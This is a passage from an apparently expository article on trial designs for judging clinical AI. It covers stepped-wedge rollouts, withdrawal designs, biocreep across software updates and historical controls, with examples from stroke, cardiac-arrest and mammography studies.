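*Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reports an early use of this design for AI, at four stroke centres in the Houston area between January 2021 and February 2022. The software, made by Viz.ai, checks brain scans for a blockage in a large artery. If it finds one, it alerts the stroke team on their phones within minutes, and they can view the scan and message one another in the same app. Doctors can often remove such a blockage through a catheter.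 This operation, called thrombectomy, works better the sooner they do it.

The researchers decided against randomising individual patients. Stroke care is urgent and involves many people, and they feared that patients could suffer if staff were unsure whether an alert would come or whether they could use the app. They were also reluctant to withhold the software for long once a centre had it, because earlier studies had reported benefits, the FDA had cleared it and Medicare paid hospitals extra for using it. But the earlier studies mostly compared a single hospital before and after it adopted the software. American stroke centres are always trying to shorten the time to thrombectomy, partly because their certification depends on it, so treatment might have become faster without the software.

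After four months without alerts, the centres were to switch them on one at a time, six weeks apart. The researchers randomised the order of three centres and put the large academic centre last because its many trainees needed more preparation. All the centres sent scans to the software from the start, but staff saw no alerts until their centre's date.

Among 243 patients who had a thrombectomy, the median time from arrival to the start of the operation was 100 minutes before the switch and 88 after. In the main analysis, the estimated saving was 11.2 minutes (95% confidence interval 4.2 to 18.2). This analysis adjusted for the centre and for patients' age, sex and stroke severity, but it left out the term for time that the full standard model includes. When the researchers added time since the start of the trial, the estimate was almost the same, at 11.3 minutes, but the interval widened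 (0.5 to 22.1). They also found no trend within the periods before or after the switch, which is some reassurance that the saving was not part of a general improvement.

The trial did not show that patients recovered better with the software. Three months after their stroke, 42% of patients treated with it could live independently, compared with 32% of the others, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.47). After adjustment, the interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.42 to 4.0, so the results are consistent with either serious harm or great benefit. Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues note that their trial was probably too small to detect the effect of an 11-minute gain on recovery.

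Deaths fell from 44 of 140 patients (31%) to 13 of 103 (13%), too large a difference to be explained by chance alone. But this compares earlier with later patients without adjusting for centre or time, the same calculation that made a harmful AI look helpful in the table. The researchers had no clear explanation for the fall, though they mention that blockages in the internal carotid artery, which carry a higher risk of death, were somewhat less common in the later group. The trial also counted only patients who had a thrombectomy, so if the alerts changed which patients doctors operated on, the two groups would differ for that reason too.

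### A Korean trial whose human arm has already ended

*Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) sets out the protocol for VITAL-MD, a larger trial with cardiac arrests as its main outcome. The AI, DeepCARS, estimates a patient's risk of cardiac arrest within 24 hours from routine measurements of heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and temperature. When the risk passes a threshold, the hospital's rapid response team gets an alert and reviews the patient. Before the switch, the same teams rely on conventional warning scores, so the trial measures what DeepCARS adds to those scores.

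Four South Korean teaching hospitals took part from 1 April 2025 to 31 March 2026. An independent statistician randomised the order in which they switched. The year had five periods of 2.4 months, as in the table above. Each hospital had a seven-day gap around its switch, about the length of an average stay. The main analysis leaves out patients who were in hospital under both conditions.

That analysis covers only patients whose risk passed the threshold at least once. Before each switch, the AI calculated scores but clinicians couldn't see them, so the researchers can identify high-risk patients the same way in both conditions. They planned for about 7,000 such patients among nearly 73,000 admissions. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a fall in cardiac arrests from 6.7% to 4.0%, a 40% reduction, but the trial could easily miss a smaller benefit.

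All four hospitals have switched to the AI, and Kim and colleagues expect the first results in 2027. On the planned schedule, the last hospital switched in January 2026, so the human comparison arm ended about a year or more before the first results. If the confidence interval includes both a useful benefit and no effect, the researchers can't narrow it by extending that arm. To collect more comparison data, they would have to persuade hospitals to turn the AI off or find others that have never used it.

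An independent board checked the trial's safety at the second, third and fourth switches. It compared the rate of cardiac arrests with the rate in the same months of earlier years, and a rise of more than 50% would have prompted a review. This check could detect a very large harm but would probably miss a moderate one, especially if arrests were becoming rarer for other reasons.

### Few sites

Four hospitals can switch in 24 orders. In Houston, the researchers fixed which hospital would switch last, leaving only six. Even if the software made no difference, the order that made it look best would have a one-in-six chance of being drawn. A statistically significant result from so few sites therefore depends heavily on the statistical model's assumptions about how patients and hospitals vary.

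Kim and colleagues plan a small-sample correction, which widens the confidence interval to allow for the small number of hospitals. They also chose hospitals of similar size, each with about 850 beds. They assessed six, but two had shut down their rapid response systems for financial reasons, leaving four. They concede that with only four hospitals, the trial can estimate the variation between hospitals only imprecisely. Adding more sites is the better remedy, and the rollout need not take longer if several sites switch at each step.

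### Effects that grow or fade

Staff may get better at using an AI with practice, or they may start to ignore its alerts. The standard model can then give badly wrong estimates, because it compares hospitals that switch later partly with hospitals that already have the AI. If the AI's benefit in hospital A is still growing when hospital D switches, the model attributes some of A's improvement to the general trend, and D seems to fall behind that trend.

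Lee and colleagues give a formula for this case too. With four hospitals that differ from one another by much more than chance variation, the model's estimate is approximately

1.0 × δ₁ + 0.3 × δ₂ − 0.1 × δ₃ − 0.2 × δ₄

where δ₁ is the AI's effect in a hospital's first period of use, δ₂ its effect in the second, and so on. Suppose the AI does nothing for the first two periods and then lowers the death rate by 0.5 percentage points. Its average effect over the four periods is a fall of 0.25 points, but the model estimates a rise of 0.15. In a simulation with 18 sites and ten periods, Lee and colleagues likewise got a negative average estimate from the standard model when every true effect was zero or positive.

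Researchers usually respond by estimating a separate effect for each length of exposure and averaging them. This works if the effect depends on exposure, but it can also give the wrong sign if the effect depends on the calendar date. Lee and colleagues therefore advise researchers to decide before the trial which kind of change to expect. *How should a cluster randomized trial be analyzed?* suggests that a simple app may have an immediate and steady effect, while staff may forget their training or improve with practice. With an AI, both kinds of change are likely at once, since staff gain experience at their own site while the developer updates the software everywhere on one date. Lee and colleagues did not study that combination.

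They did find a partial safeguard: analysing the data as if patients in the same hospital were no more alike than patients in different ones. In the example, the weights become 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, and the estimate becomes a fall of 0.05 points, which is in the right direction but only a fifth of the true average. This kind of analysis is also usually less precise.

### Staff who move and software that changes

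Some Houston doctors rotated between the four centres, and the habits they carried with them could have biased the result in either direction. The same problem arises in a holdout where the same doctors work with and without the AI. VITAL-MD's seven-day gaps do not solve it, because they separate patients, and doctors' habits may last for months.

Researchers can instead group sites that share staff into one unit and switch them together. The protocol *Systematic assessment of the medical utility of radiology and diagnostic Artificial Intelligence*, for a British trial of fracture-detection software, puts two Oxfordshire emergency departments in one cluster, so anyone who works at both has the same software at both. Combining sites leaves fewer units to randomise. If that would leave too few units, researchers can keep the sites separate, record who worked where and repeat the analysis without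 the patients whom rotating staff treated.

An update during the rollout raises a different problem. If the developer installs a new version at every site in period 4 of the table, hospital A's results come from two versions, while hospital D's come only from the new one. The VITAL-MD protocol specifies a single version of DeepCARS, 1.3.2, but hospitals may be using a later one by the time the results appear in 2027.

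If researchers can't prevent an update, they can treat the AI's effect as changing on a known date. According to Lee and colleagues, the standard model's estimate usually stays close to the average effect over the periods that can be compared, even when the effect changes in this way. But an update that arrives in the last period adds nothing to that average. To estimate the new version's effect, researchers need at least one period in which some sites have it and others have no AI.

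### Keeping a comparison after the last step

The simplest extension is to make the last site wait longer before it switches. If hospital D waited until period 9, periods 5 to 8 would each still have one hospital without the AI. Lee and colleagues suggest adding a site that stays without the AI for the whole trial, which would allow researchers to estimate the effect even in the last period. They did not test this design. But the later comparisons would depend on a single hospital, where a new head of intensive care could change the death rate by more than the AI does. Organisers should choose the last hospital by lot. One that goes last because it is unprepared, or because its doctors dislike the AI, may follow a different trend from the rest.

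Once every site has the AI, the organisation can withdraw it temporarily. *Disinvestment in the presence of uncertainty* describes a stepped wedge in reverse, in which every site starts with a routine service and loses it in random order. In the four-hospital example, hospital D might switch the AI off in period 6, and its death rate would then be 0.2 points lower than in the other three.

Two trials unrelated to AI randomised the order in which hospital wards lost and then regained a service. *Impact of disinvestment from weekend allied health services* (Haines, Bowles and colleagues, 2017) reports both trials, which ran on 12 wards in Melbourne. In the first, with 14,834 patients, the wards lost weekend physiotherapy, social work and similar services one after another in random order. In the second, with 12,674 patients, the wards that were still open got a redesigned weekend service, also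 in random order. Sheikh (2017), in *Decommissioning care*, called this the first published example of removing and reinstating a service in this way.

Without the weekend service, patients stayed 1.3 days longer in the first trial but 1.6 days less in the second. The difference may be partly because the second trial tested a different service. Staff also likely needed time to adjust. When the researchers left out each ward's first month after the removal, the 1.3 days shrank to 0.3, and the wards without the service met the standard for non-inferiority on length of stay. A hospital that switches off an AI and counts deaths over the next four weeks could likewise measure the disruption instead of the AI's value.

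The Melbourne trials also show how to make withdrawal acceptable. Managers agreed in advance on rules for stopping, and the protocol, *Application of a novel disinvestment research design*, provided for monthly safety checks. Clinicians could restore the service for an individual patient under agreed criteria. Haines and colleagues report that clinicians did so only 14 times in each trial.

Randomised withdrawal of AI has so far been brief. *Evidence of a cognitive bias in the quantification of COVID-19 with CT* describes a hospital where doctors already used software to measure lung damage on CT scans. For about three weeks in early 2022, researchers randomly turned it off for half the scans and showed radiologists a notice in its place. They studied how radiologists measured the damage, not what happened to patients. Researchers in the British fracture trial plan a longer test, turning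 the software on and off in alternate months for six months and randomly choosing which clusters start with it on. A trial that withdraws an established AI site by site and tracks patients' deaths or complications still appears to be only a proposal. Like any trial among staff who have grown used to an AI, it could show whether a hospital should keep the AI but not whether patients were better off before it arrived.

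Hospitals that refuse to switch the AI off will still have to install new versions of it, and they can draw lots for the order. Until the last hospital upgrades, some have the new version and others the old. This allows a randomised comparison of the two versions, but not of either with people working alone. Lee and colleagues mention "replacement" designs, variations on the stepped wedge that accommodate more than one intervention, but neither Houston nor VITAL-MD used one. A hospital group that wants to use such a design has to control when each site gets an update, because the two versions can't be compared side by side if the supplier upgrades every site at once.

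## Comparing versions of the AI with one another

An organisation that uses AI for every case can still randomly assign patients to the old or new version of the AI, and the difference in outcomes estimates the update's effect. Such a trial avoids the refusals METR encountered among software developers, because nobody has to work without AI. But detecting a given difference takes as many patients as it would with a holdout, and an update may well change outcomes less than introducing the AI did.

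When a trial compares two versions of the AI with each other, researchers who want to estimate how either version compares with people have to combine the trial's result with that of an older trial that had a human comparison group.

### Linking a new version to the last human trial

Drug researchers often make this kind of calculation. Once trials have shown that a drug saves lives, it is usually unethical to give other patients a placebo. Researchers therefore test the next drug against the existing one and work out how it would have compared with a placebo. Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, write this as

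θ<sub>NP</sub> = θ<sub>NS</sub> + θ<sub>SP</sub>

Here N is the new drug, S the standard one and P the placebo, and each θ is the logarithm of the ratio between two groups' event rates. For an AI, N is the new version, S the old version from the human trial and P people working without AI. Adding the logarithms is the same as multiplying the ratios. If the old version leads to 0.88 times as many bad outcomes as people working without AI, and the new version leads to 0.95 times as many as the old, then the new version leads to 0.88 × 0.95 ≈ 0.84 times as many as people without AI, or 16% fewer.

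The uncertainty adds up too, because the variance of the combined estimate is the sum of the variances of its parts. Suppose the anchor is the MASAI trial, which found an interval cancer ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), and a second trial of the same size finds no difference between the version tested in MASAI and its first update. The combined estimate is still 0.88, but the confidence interval widens to 0.58 to 1.34. After ten updates, each with its own trial and no measured difference, it runs from 0.33 to 2.37, so screening with the latest version could result in anywhere from a third as many interval cancers as screening with two human readers to more than twice as many.

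Fleming (2008), in *Current issues in non-inferiority trials*, writes that the standard treatment's effect, which serves as the anchor, should be substantial, precisely estimated and relevant to the new trial's setting. MASAI's confidence interval includes the possibility of no effect, so it would be a weak anchor for interval cancers. Many AI systems have had no human trial, and Axelsson warns that showing two treatments are equivalent adds little knowledge when neither has good evidence behind it.

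### When the old result no longer holds

The calculation also relies on the constancy assumption, that an effect measured in an earlier trial still holds under present conditions. *The ABC of non-inferiority margin setting* (Julious, 2011) defines this for two successive trials as the requirement that a treatment's effect against placebo in the first equals the effect it would have had against placebo in the second. The second trial has no placebo group, so its data can't confirm this.

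Suppose that in the last trial with a human comparison group, 5.0% of patients died under doctors working alone and 4.4% under version 1 of an AI. Then a new drug arrives that the AI recommends too rarely, as in the invented hospital. The death rate would now be 4.0% under doctors working alone, but it is 4.3% under version 1 and 4.1% under version 2. A randomised trial comparing the two versions correctly finds version 2 better by 0.2 percentage points. Adding version 1's earlier 0.6-point advantage over doctors makes version 2 look 0.8 points better than doctors, when it is 0.1 points worse.

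Drug trials give some idea of how often effects change. Duro, Julious and Ren (2022), in *An investigation of the constancy of effect in Cochrane systematic reviews*, examined 2,489 placebo-controlled trials from 236 reviews. In 58.5% of the reviews, effects tended to be smaller in later trials, and in a similar share the placebo groups' results tended to improve. They estimated by regression that the latest trial's effect was about 12% smaller than the earlier trials had suggested, with an interval from 24% smaller to 1% larger. Part of the shrinkage may be unrelated to changing conditions, because later trials were often bigger and small early trials can exaggerate an effect.

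Selection exaggerates early results as well. Duro and colleagues cite a calculation for two trials in sequence, in which the second goes ahead only if the first finds a statistically significant effect. If the first has 80% power, its estimated effect will be 11% larger on average than the second's. The same selection occurs when a hospital adopts an AI because its trial succeeded and then uses that trial as the anchor. But if doctors have since become worse at working without the AI, its advantage over them is larger today than it was in the old trial.

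### Biocreep

Even if conditions stay the same, an AI can get worse through a series of updates that each pass their trial. Suppose the AI starts with a death rate of 4.4%, against 5.0% for doctors, and each update raises the AI's rate by a relative 2% but still passes as non-inferior to the version before it. The AI becomes worse than the doctors at the seventh update, and after ten updates its death rate is 5.4%, a relative increase of 22% (1.02<sup>10</sup> ≈ 1.22).

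Drug researchers call this biocreep. *A victim of its own progress*, a paper on migraine drugs, describes trials showing that drug B is non-inferior to drug A, and then that drug C is non-inferior to drug B, while nobody checks C against A or a placebo. Medical devices are a closer parallel to software. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins* raises the same concern about new heart stents and valves that are tested only against the previous generation. Some of these trials would have accepted a new device with more than one and a half times as many bad outcomes as the old one.

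An update exactly 2% worse has only a 2.5% chance of passing a test with a 2% margin, so that margin alone would not let ten such updates through. But the test would need about 850,000 patients on each version to have an 80% chance of passing an update as good as the old version. A hospital group would more likely choose a margin of, say, 10%, which requires about 34,000 patients per version. An update that is 2% worse would then pass about 60% of the time, and a developer whose update fails can submit another.

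Poorly run non-inferiority trials make it easier for a worse version of the AI to pass. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if only 10% of participants switch to the other group's treatment, the chance of wrongly declaring non-inferiority can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. The same could happen in a trial of two AI versions if doctors used both and applied advice from one to patients assigned to the other. *Through the looking glass* points out that a trial unable to distinguish an effective treatment from an ineffective one may still find non-inferiority. For example, if nurses ignore the alerts from both versions, patients will fare equally well with either, even if the new version is much worse.

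### How often it happens

The 22% figure is based on the assumption that every update is worse than the last. If some are better, gains and losses partly cancel out. Everson-Stewart and Emerson simulated chains of one placebo-controlled trial followed by ten non-inferiority trials, and counted the chains in which an ineffective drug was approved. They called a drug ineffective if the event rate on placebo was at most 1.10 times the rate on the drug. For the first drug in each chain, the true ratio was 1.5.

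When each drug's effect stayed constant, at most 6% of chains led to the approval of an ineffective drug, and in many settings none did. When the share of patients who could benefit fell steadily from 95% to 45%, the maximum rose to 16.3%. With five times as many events per trial, it was still 10.2%. When researchers also ignored the uncertainty in the standard drug's effect, up to 48% of chains led to the approval of an ineffective drug and up to 36% to the approval of a harmful one. Chains were more likely to go wrong if the first trial had overestimated its drug's effect.

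The low rates occurred when each new drug had to keep at least half of the standard drug's estimated effect against placebo, with an allowance for the uncertainty of the whole chain of comparisons. Many AI updates may lack such a safeguard. Comparing each version only with the previous one is closer to the simulation that ignored that uncertainty.

Evidence from real trials is mixed. Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, used the margins from 174 trials to calculate, for each trial, the probability that a treatment declared non-inferior was truly worse than the standard. The median was 56%, but this assumes that 69% of the treatments entering such trials were worse. If half were worse, the average would be 36%. Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, found that new treatments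 in registered non-inferiority trials did slightly better than the standard on average. This suggests that general decline was not imminent, but it doesn't rule out decline in a particular field or product.

### Choosing what to test an update against

In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) argue that this problem is a greater risk with AI than with drugs because developers can change software quickly and easily. An update may be worse because the developer wanted a cheaper or simpler model, or because the training data no longer represent the patients.

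In their simulations, an approved update could be up to five percentage points worse on sensitivity or specificity if it was better on the other. In one scenario, proposed updates alternated between lowering sensitivity and lowering specificity, each time by 2.5 points, while raising the other measure by 1.25 points. In another, updates improved for a while and then alternated between periods of decline and improvement. The table shows the final sensitivity.

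| Each update has to pass a test against | Updates that gradually decline | Updates that improve, then fluctuate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the original stays in use | 79% | 70% |
| The latest approved version | 72% | 80% |
| The original version | 78% | 75% |
| Every version approved so far | 78% | 80% |

Testing against the latest version allowed biocreep in the first scenario, even though every approved update had to be better on one measure. Testing against the original prevented it, but in the second scenario the developer lost about half of the earlier gains, because an update much worse than the latest version could still beat the original. Testing against every approved version avoided both problems.

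That stricter test approves improvements more slowly. When every update was a large improvement, average sensitivity over the period was 75%, compared with 77% when updates had to pass only against the latest version. The stricter test also failed when the ranking of versions kept changing over time, with an average sensitivity of 69%, below the 71% from never updating. These figures all measure accuracy, which a developer can compare by running every old version silently on the same patient's records. But a patient's outcome reflects only the version that staff used.

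### Keeping a frozen reference version

To compare outcomes, an organisation has to keep treating some patients with an old version. It can keep the version from the last human trial unchanged as a frozen reference, and randomly assign a small share of patients to it. Each update then has to be non-inferior to the frozen version, so the losses that each test permits no longer add up. Comparing the current version with people also requires only the human trial and one comparison with the frozen version. In the MASAI example, the interval after ten updates would therefore still be 0.58 to 1.34, instead of 0.33 to 2.37.

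The organisation also has to choose the margin. *A victim of its own progress* recommends basing margins at least partly on the original placebo-controlled trial. For the AI that lowered deaths from 5.0% to 4.4%, a hospital might let all updates together lose at most half of the 0.6-point benefit.

A frozen version of the AI becomes outdated as patients, equipment and practice change. If the hospital replaces its scanners, the frozen version may misread the new images, and then almost any update will beat it. Even an update that is 10% worse than the version before it could easily pass. The comparison would still be accurate about which of the two versions is better, but it would no longer protect patients from a decline between updates.

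Keeping some patients on a frozen version also harms them if newer versions are better, and the larger the improvement, the harder this is to justify. Suppose 4.4% of patients die with the frozen version and 4.0% with the current one. A hospital group that keeps 5% of its 100,000 annual patients on the frozen version would have about 20 more deaths a year than if it used the current version for everyone.

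The group could instead freeze a newer version every few years and run it alongside the old reference long enough to measure the difference. If it replaced the reference once in ten updates, three trials would connect the latest version to people, instead of eleven. If several candidates are ready at once, the group can test them against the same reference in a single trial. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design*, about how long patients need to take a treatment, notes that biocreep doesn't arise if researchers evaluate all the options together. But no comparison between AI versions can detect a change in how well people would do without AI.

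### Estimating the effect of a version nobody has tested

A hospital might reuse data from an old trial instead of running a new one each time the AI is updated. *Just Trial Once* (Chen and Oberst, 2025) shows how to calculate limits on patient outcomes under a model that was never in a trial. When the new model gives a patient the same output as a model in the trial, the trial data already include outcomes for such patients.

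Their method starts from a trial that randomly assigns hospitals or groups of staff to different models or to no AI, and it makes four assumptions:

- A model affects patients only through its output for them and through its general performance, such as its accuracy, which influences how far staff trust it.
- For the same patient and output, a better-performing model never leads to a worse outcome.
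- When a model raises no alert, patients fare as they would without any AI.
- Outcomes have a known minimum and maximum. Survival, for instance, lies between 0% and 100%.

If the new model raises no alert for a patient, the analyst can estimate survival from the group without AI and from any trial model that also raised none. If it raises an alert that trial models also raised, survival with a less accurate trial model sets a lower limit on survival with the new one, and survival with a more accurate trial model sets an upper limit. If no trial model alerted staff to such patients, their survival could be anything from 0% to 100%.

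Chen and Oberst illustrate this with 5,000 simulated patients of four equally common types. One model in the trial alerts staff to the second type, and another to the third and fourth. New model A alerts them to the second, third and fourth types, and new model B to the first and second. The table shows the figures implied by the probabilities they chose, with the limits that a very large trial would give.

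| Model | Accuracy | True survival | Limits from the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | not applicable | 30% | in the trial |
| First trial model | 43% | 44% | in the trial |
| Second trial model | 38% | 57% | in the trial |
| New model A | 48% | 71% | 70% to 83% |
| New model B | 63% | 48% | 36% to 63% |

Model B is the most accurate, but model A saves more patients, so a hospital that chose by accuracy would pick the wrong model. Patients of the first type are the most likely to fall ill, but an alert hardly helps them, perhaps because doctors are already watching them. The trial data show that A beats everything in the trial, because its lower limit of 70% is above 57%, but not whether B beats the second trial model.

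The limits are narrow enough to be useful here because alerts raise survival by more than 50 percentage points for most types of patient. Suppose instead that an AI lowered deaths by 0.6 points, and an update to it alerts staff to another 3% of patients, none of whom would have had an alert in the trial. Those patients alone widen the limits on the death rate by 3 points, five times the AI's whole effect. The method also needs outputs that match exactly, which is easy with a yes-or-no alert, but two language models will rarely write the same treatment plan.

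A trial with at least two models can test the second and third assumptions. The second is false if patients who get the same output from both models fare worse with the better-performing one. The third is false if patients without an alert fare differently under the two models, which could happen if nurses watch patients less closely when a trusted AI gives no alert. Chen and Oberst therefore recommend including several models in a trial. Passing these checks doesn't prove that the assumptions hold for a future model. Chen and Oberst's model of outcomes also doesn't include the date, so applying an old trial's results to today's patients still requires the constancy assumption.

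### Testing a new version in conditions shaped by the old one

A new randomised trial of two versions avoids that assumption, but it can still mispredict what will happen when everyone gets the new one. Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, describe this problem at Roblox, an online gaming platform. When Roblox tests a new recommendation system on a small share of users, the old system still determines what most people play. It therefore also shapes which games become popular, what their creators make and what data the new system learns from. Zheng and Zhao define the resulting bias as

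bias = effect measured in the test − effect if everyone switched

Some researchers expect small tests to usually underestimate the benefit of a new recommendation system, which favours the version already in use. A game that the new system recommends may need thousands of players to catch on, and a small test doesn't have that many.

In one of Zheng and Zhao's examples, tests of a new format for the pictures that advertise games found no significant effect, but analyses after launch found an improvement, possibly because creators had redesigned their pictures to suit the format. In the other, changes to the ranking formula appeared to help more after launch than before. Zheng and Zhao publish no figures for either example and don't explain how they measured the later effects, so a long-term trend unrelated to the changes could account for part of the difference.

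The cleanest remedy is to train each version only on data from its own users and give both the same number of users, but Zheng and Zhao warn that this can be prohibitively expensive. A less expensive remedy is to increase the new version's share of users in stages, including a period at 50%, and see whether its measured advantage grows. The bias may be smaller in medicine because hospital patients don't make one another's treatments popular. But staff adapt to the version they use most, and a new version often learns from records that the old one has influenced. Once the new version handles 95% of cases, a frozen reference version is at a disadvantage instead, so comparing the two could exaggerate how much the AI has improved.

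## Historical controls and reconstructed comparison groups

An organisation may have moved every case to an AI without running a trial, keeping a holdout or randomising the rollout. It can still use its old records as a historical control, which is a comparison group made up of cases handled before the switch. The simplest calculation subtracts the old rate of bad outcomes from the new one. The difference equals the AI's effect only if the rate would have stayed the same without the AI.

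### Pocock's conditions

In 1976 the statistician Stuart Pocock published six conditions for accepting an earlier group as a control. *Combining Real-World and Randomized Control Trial Data Using Data-Adaptive Weighting* (Harton, Segal and colleagues, 2021) discusses how far electronic health records can meet them. The table applies the conditions to a hospital that compares its patients from before and after it adopts an AI.

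| Pocock's condition | Can the hospital meet it? |
|---|---|
| The earlier group had a precisely defined standard treatment, the same as today's controls get | Partly. Records show the main treatment, but the care around it may have changed |
| The group came from a recent study with the same entry requirements | Not strictly, since routine patients were in no study. The hospital can apply the same entry rules to both periods |
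| Researchers evaluate the treatment in the same way | Only if tests, definitions and record-keeping stayed the same |
| Important patient characteristics are comparable | It can check those it recorded |
| The same organisation and largely the same investigators did the earlier study | Mostly, though staff come and go |
| Nothing else suggests that results would differ | Rarely |

*Summarising salient information on historical controls* (Hatswell, Freemantle and colleagues, 2020) reports that historical data only occasionally meet Pocock's conditions exactly. Pocock wrote those conditions for adding earlier patients to a randomised control group, as *The Use of External Controls in FDA Regulatory Decision Making* (Jahanshahi, Gregg and colleagues, 2021) points out. Researchers who have both groups can compare them, and if the current controls do better than the earlier ones, something has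 changed. A hospital that uses AI for everyone has no current controls, so it has to rely on earlier patients alone and can't make this check.

### How an AI that does nothing can seem to help

Changes in the mix of patients can distort a before-and-after comparison, as can a secular trend such as the arrival of the new drug in the invented hospital. Suppose 20% of a hospital's patients are frail and 15% of them die, while 2.5% of the others die. The overall death rate is 5.0%. If the frail share drops to 15% the next year, perhaps because another hospital opens nearby, the death rate falls to 4.4%, although no patient's risk has changed.

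Changes in recording can have the same effect. Harton and colleagues note that health records may capture from 30% to 90% of deaths, because many people die elsewhere. If a hospital installs a new records system along with its AI, and the share of deaths it captures drops from 90% to 80%, the recorded death rate will fall from 4.5% to 4.0% even if the true rate stays at 5.0%. The AI can also change what gets recorded. An AI that looks for sepsis prompts more tests, which find mild cases that doctors used to miss, so sepsis seems to become more common and less deadly.

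Historical comparisons can also mislead because managers often buy a new system after a bad year. A hospital with 2,000 patients a year and a steady 5% risk of death expects 100 deaths, but chance alone will sometimes produce 120. If its managers respond by adopting a useless AI, they should expect about 100 deaths the following year and will probably credit the AI with preventing 20. This is regression to the mean. The remedy is to use the average of several earlier years as the baseline, leaving out the year that prompted the purchase.

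A small study from Taiwan shows how much the choice of baseline matters. In *Implementation of a machine learning application in preoperative risk assessment*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) describe a tool they built to estimate, before surgery for a broken hip, a patient's risk of serious complications. Anaesthetists at three hospitals began using it in July 2020. In the ten months from July 2019, 18 of 545 patients (3.3%) had a serious complication or died. In the same months a year later, 8 of 500 (1.6%) did.

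The rate halved, but with so few events the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.117). A 95% confidence interval for the change runs from about 3.6 percentage points fewer complications to 0.2 more. The share of patients with unusually long stays rose slightly, from 9.2% to 10.8%, which could also be due to chance. Recorded case mix does not explain the fall in complications, since the later patients were, if anything, slightly sicker. But the later period was entirely within the COVID-19 pandemic and the earlier one only partly, a difference that Li and colleagues don't discuss.

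The baseline was also high. In the records from 2013 to March 2020 that the researchers used to build the tool, 102 of 4,448 patients (2.3%) had one of these complications. Measured against that average, the rate fell by 0.7 percentage points instead of 1.7. The researchers say they did not observe a significant effect and suggest a longer study with more patients. Such a study would reduce the role of chance but would not separate the tool's effect from the pandemic's.

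### Breast screening in Copenhagen

In *Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening*, Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues made a much larger before-and-after comparison, using breast screening in Denmark's Capital Region, which includes Copenhagen. The region introduced AI on 18 November 2021, using Transpara, the program in Sweden's MASAI trial. Until then, two radiologists had read every mammogram. Afterwards, one radiologist read those that the AI rated as probably normal, and two read the rest with the AI's help.

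| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 60,751 | 58,246 |
| Recalled for further tests | 3.09% | 2.46% |
| Cancer found | 0.70% | 0.82% |
| False positives | 2.39% | 1.63% |
| Invasive share of cancers found | 84.9% | 79.6% |
| Median time since last screening | 845 days | 993 days |

Radiologists also did 33.5% fewer readings. Unlike the other improvements, this reduction doesn't depend on what else changed, because the programme now needed only one reader for two-thirds of the women.

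The women in the AI period had gone 148 days longer without screening, so their cancers had more time to grow. If detection at screening rose in proportion to the time since the last one, the longer gap alone would have raised it from 0.70% to 0.82%, which is the whole observed increase. This assumption is crude, because some cancers cause symptoms and are found before the next screening, but the estimate suggests that the gap could matter as much as the AI.

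Lauritzen and colleagues tested this by comparing women with similar gaps. Vejborg (2026), in *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening*, a talk by the programme's head, gives the figures:

| Time since last screening | Cancer found before AI | Cancer found with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2.00 to 2.33 years | 0.73% | 1.03% |
| 2.33 to 2.66 years | 0.64% | 0.96% |
| 2.66 to 3.00 years | 0.66% | 0.77% |

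Detection was higher with AI in every row, and before AI it did not rise with the length of the gap. Hall (2024) reports in *Use of Mammography AI Leads to 12 Percent CDR Increase* that the researchers concluded the longer gap was not solely responsible for the increase. That is reasonable, but the difference is statistically significant only in the middle row. The two groups' gaps also hardly overlap. The middle half of women had gaps of 2.25 to 2.40 years before AI and 2.65 to 2.77 years with it. The last row contains most of the AI group, but so few women in that row were screened before AI that the confidence interval for their detection rate runs from 0.08% to 1.25%.

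The fall in recalls depends heavily on the baseline, as in Taiwan. Vejborg reports a recall rate of 2.5% in the 2018–2020 screening round, 3.09% in the year before AI and 2.46% with AI. Recalls therefore fell by a fifth from the year before AI but barely changed from the 2018–2020 round. The programme had been giving priority to women who had already had breast cancer. Their share was almost the same just before and after AI was introduced (4.6% and 4.7%), so it can't explain the fall between those periods.

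Detection also rose in the randomised MASAI trial, which makes it more likely that the AI contributed to the Danish increase. Recalls did not fall in MASAI, though. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a meta-analysis, gives the ratio of the recall rate with AI to the rate without it as 0.80 in Denmark (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 0.85) and 1.08 in MASAI (0.99 to 1.17). The meta-analysis attributes such differences to how each programme sets its threshold and settles disagreements, so the contrast doesn't prove that the Danish result is wrong. Denmark raised its threshold in May 2022, and recalls dropped from 2.72% to 2.29%.

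Lauritzen and colleagues could not separate the effect of having one reader for low-risk women from the effect of the AI's help with the others. They also could not tell how many cancers the new procedure missed, because the minimum follow-up of 180 days was too short, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) news report *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload*. Judging by the published counts, about half of the additional cancers were in situ, so some may have been harmless. In RSNA's *AI Detects More Breast Cancers with Fewer False Positives* (2024), Lauritzen calls for more research on long-term outcomes and on whether such overdiagnosis increases. In February 2026, Vejborg still listed interval cancers as the next result to report.

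### Effects too large to explain away

Historical controls work when a treatment changes outcomes by more than anything else plausibly could. Peto and Pike observe in *Design and analysis of randomized clinical trials requiring prolonged observation* that they may be enough if a new treatment cures almost everyone who would previously have died. Jahanshahi and colleagues found 45 drugs and similar products that the FDA approved between 2000 and 2019 with the help of outside comparison groups. Most were for rare diseases, and 87% of the cases relied on an objective outcome, such as survival. In a typical case, that of Zolgensma, a gene therapy for infants with a fatal muscle disease, about 90% of treated infants were alive without a ventilator, compared with 25% of 23 earlier patients.

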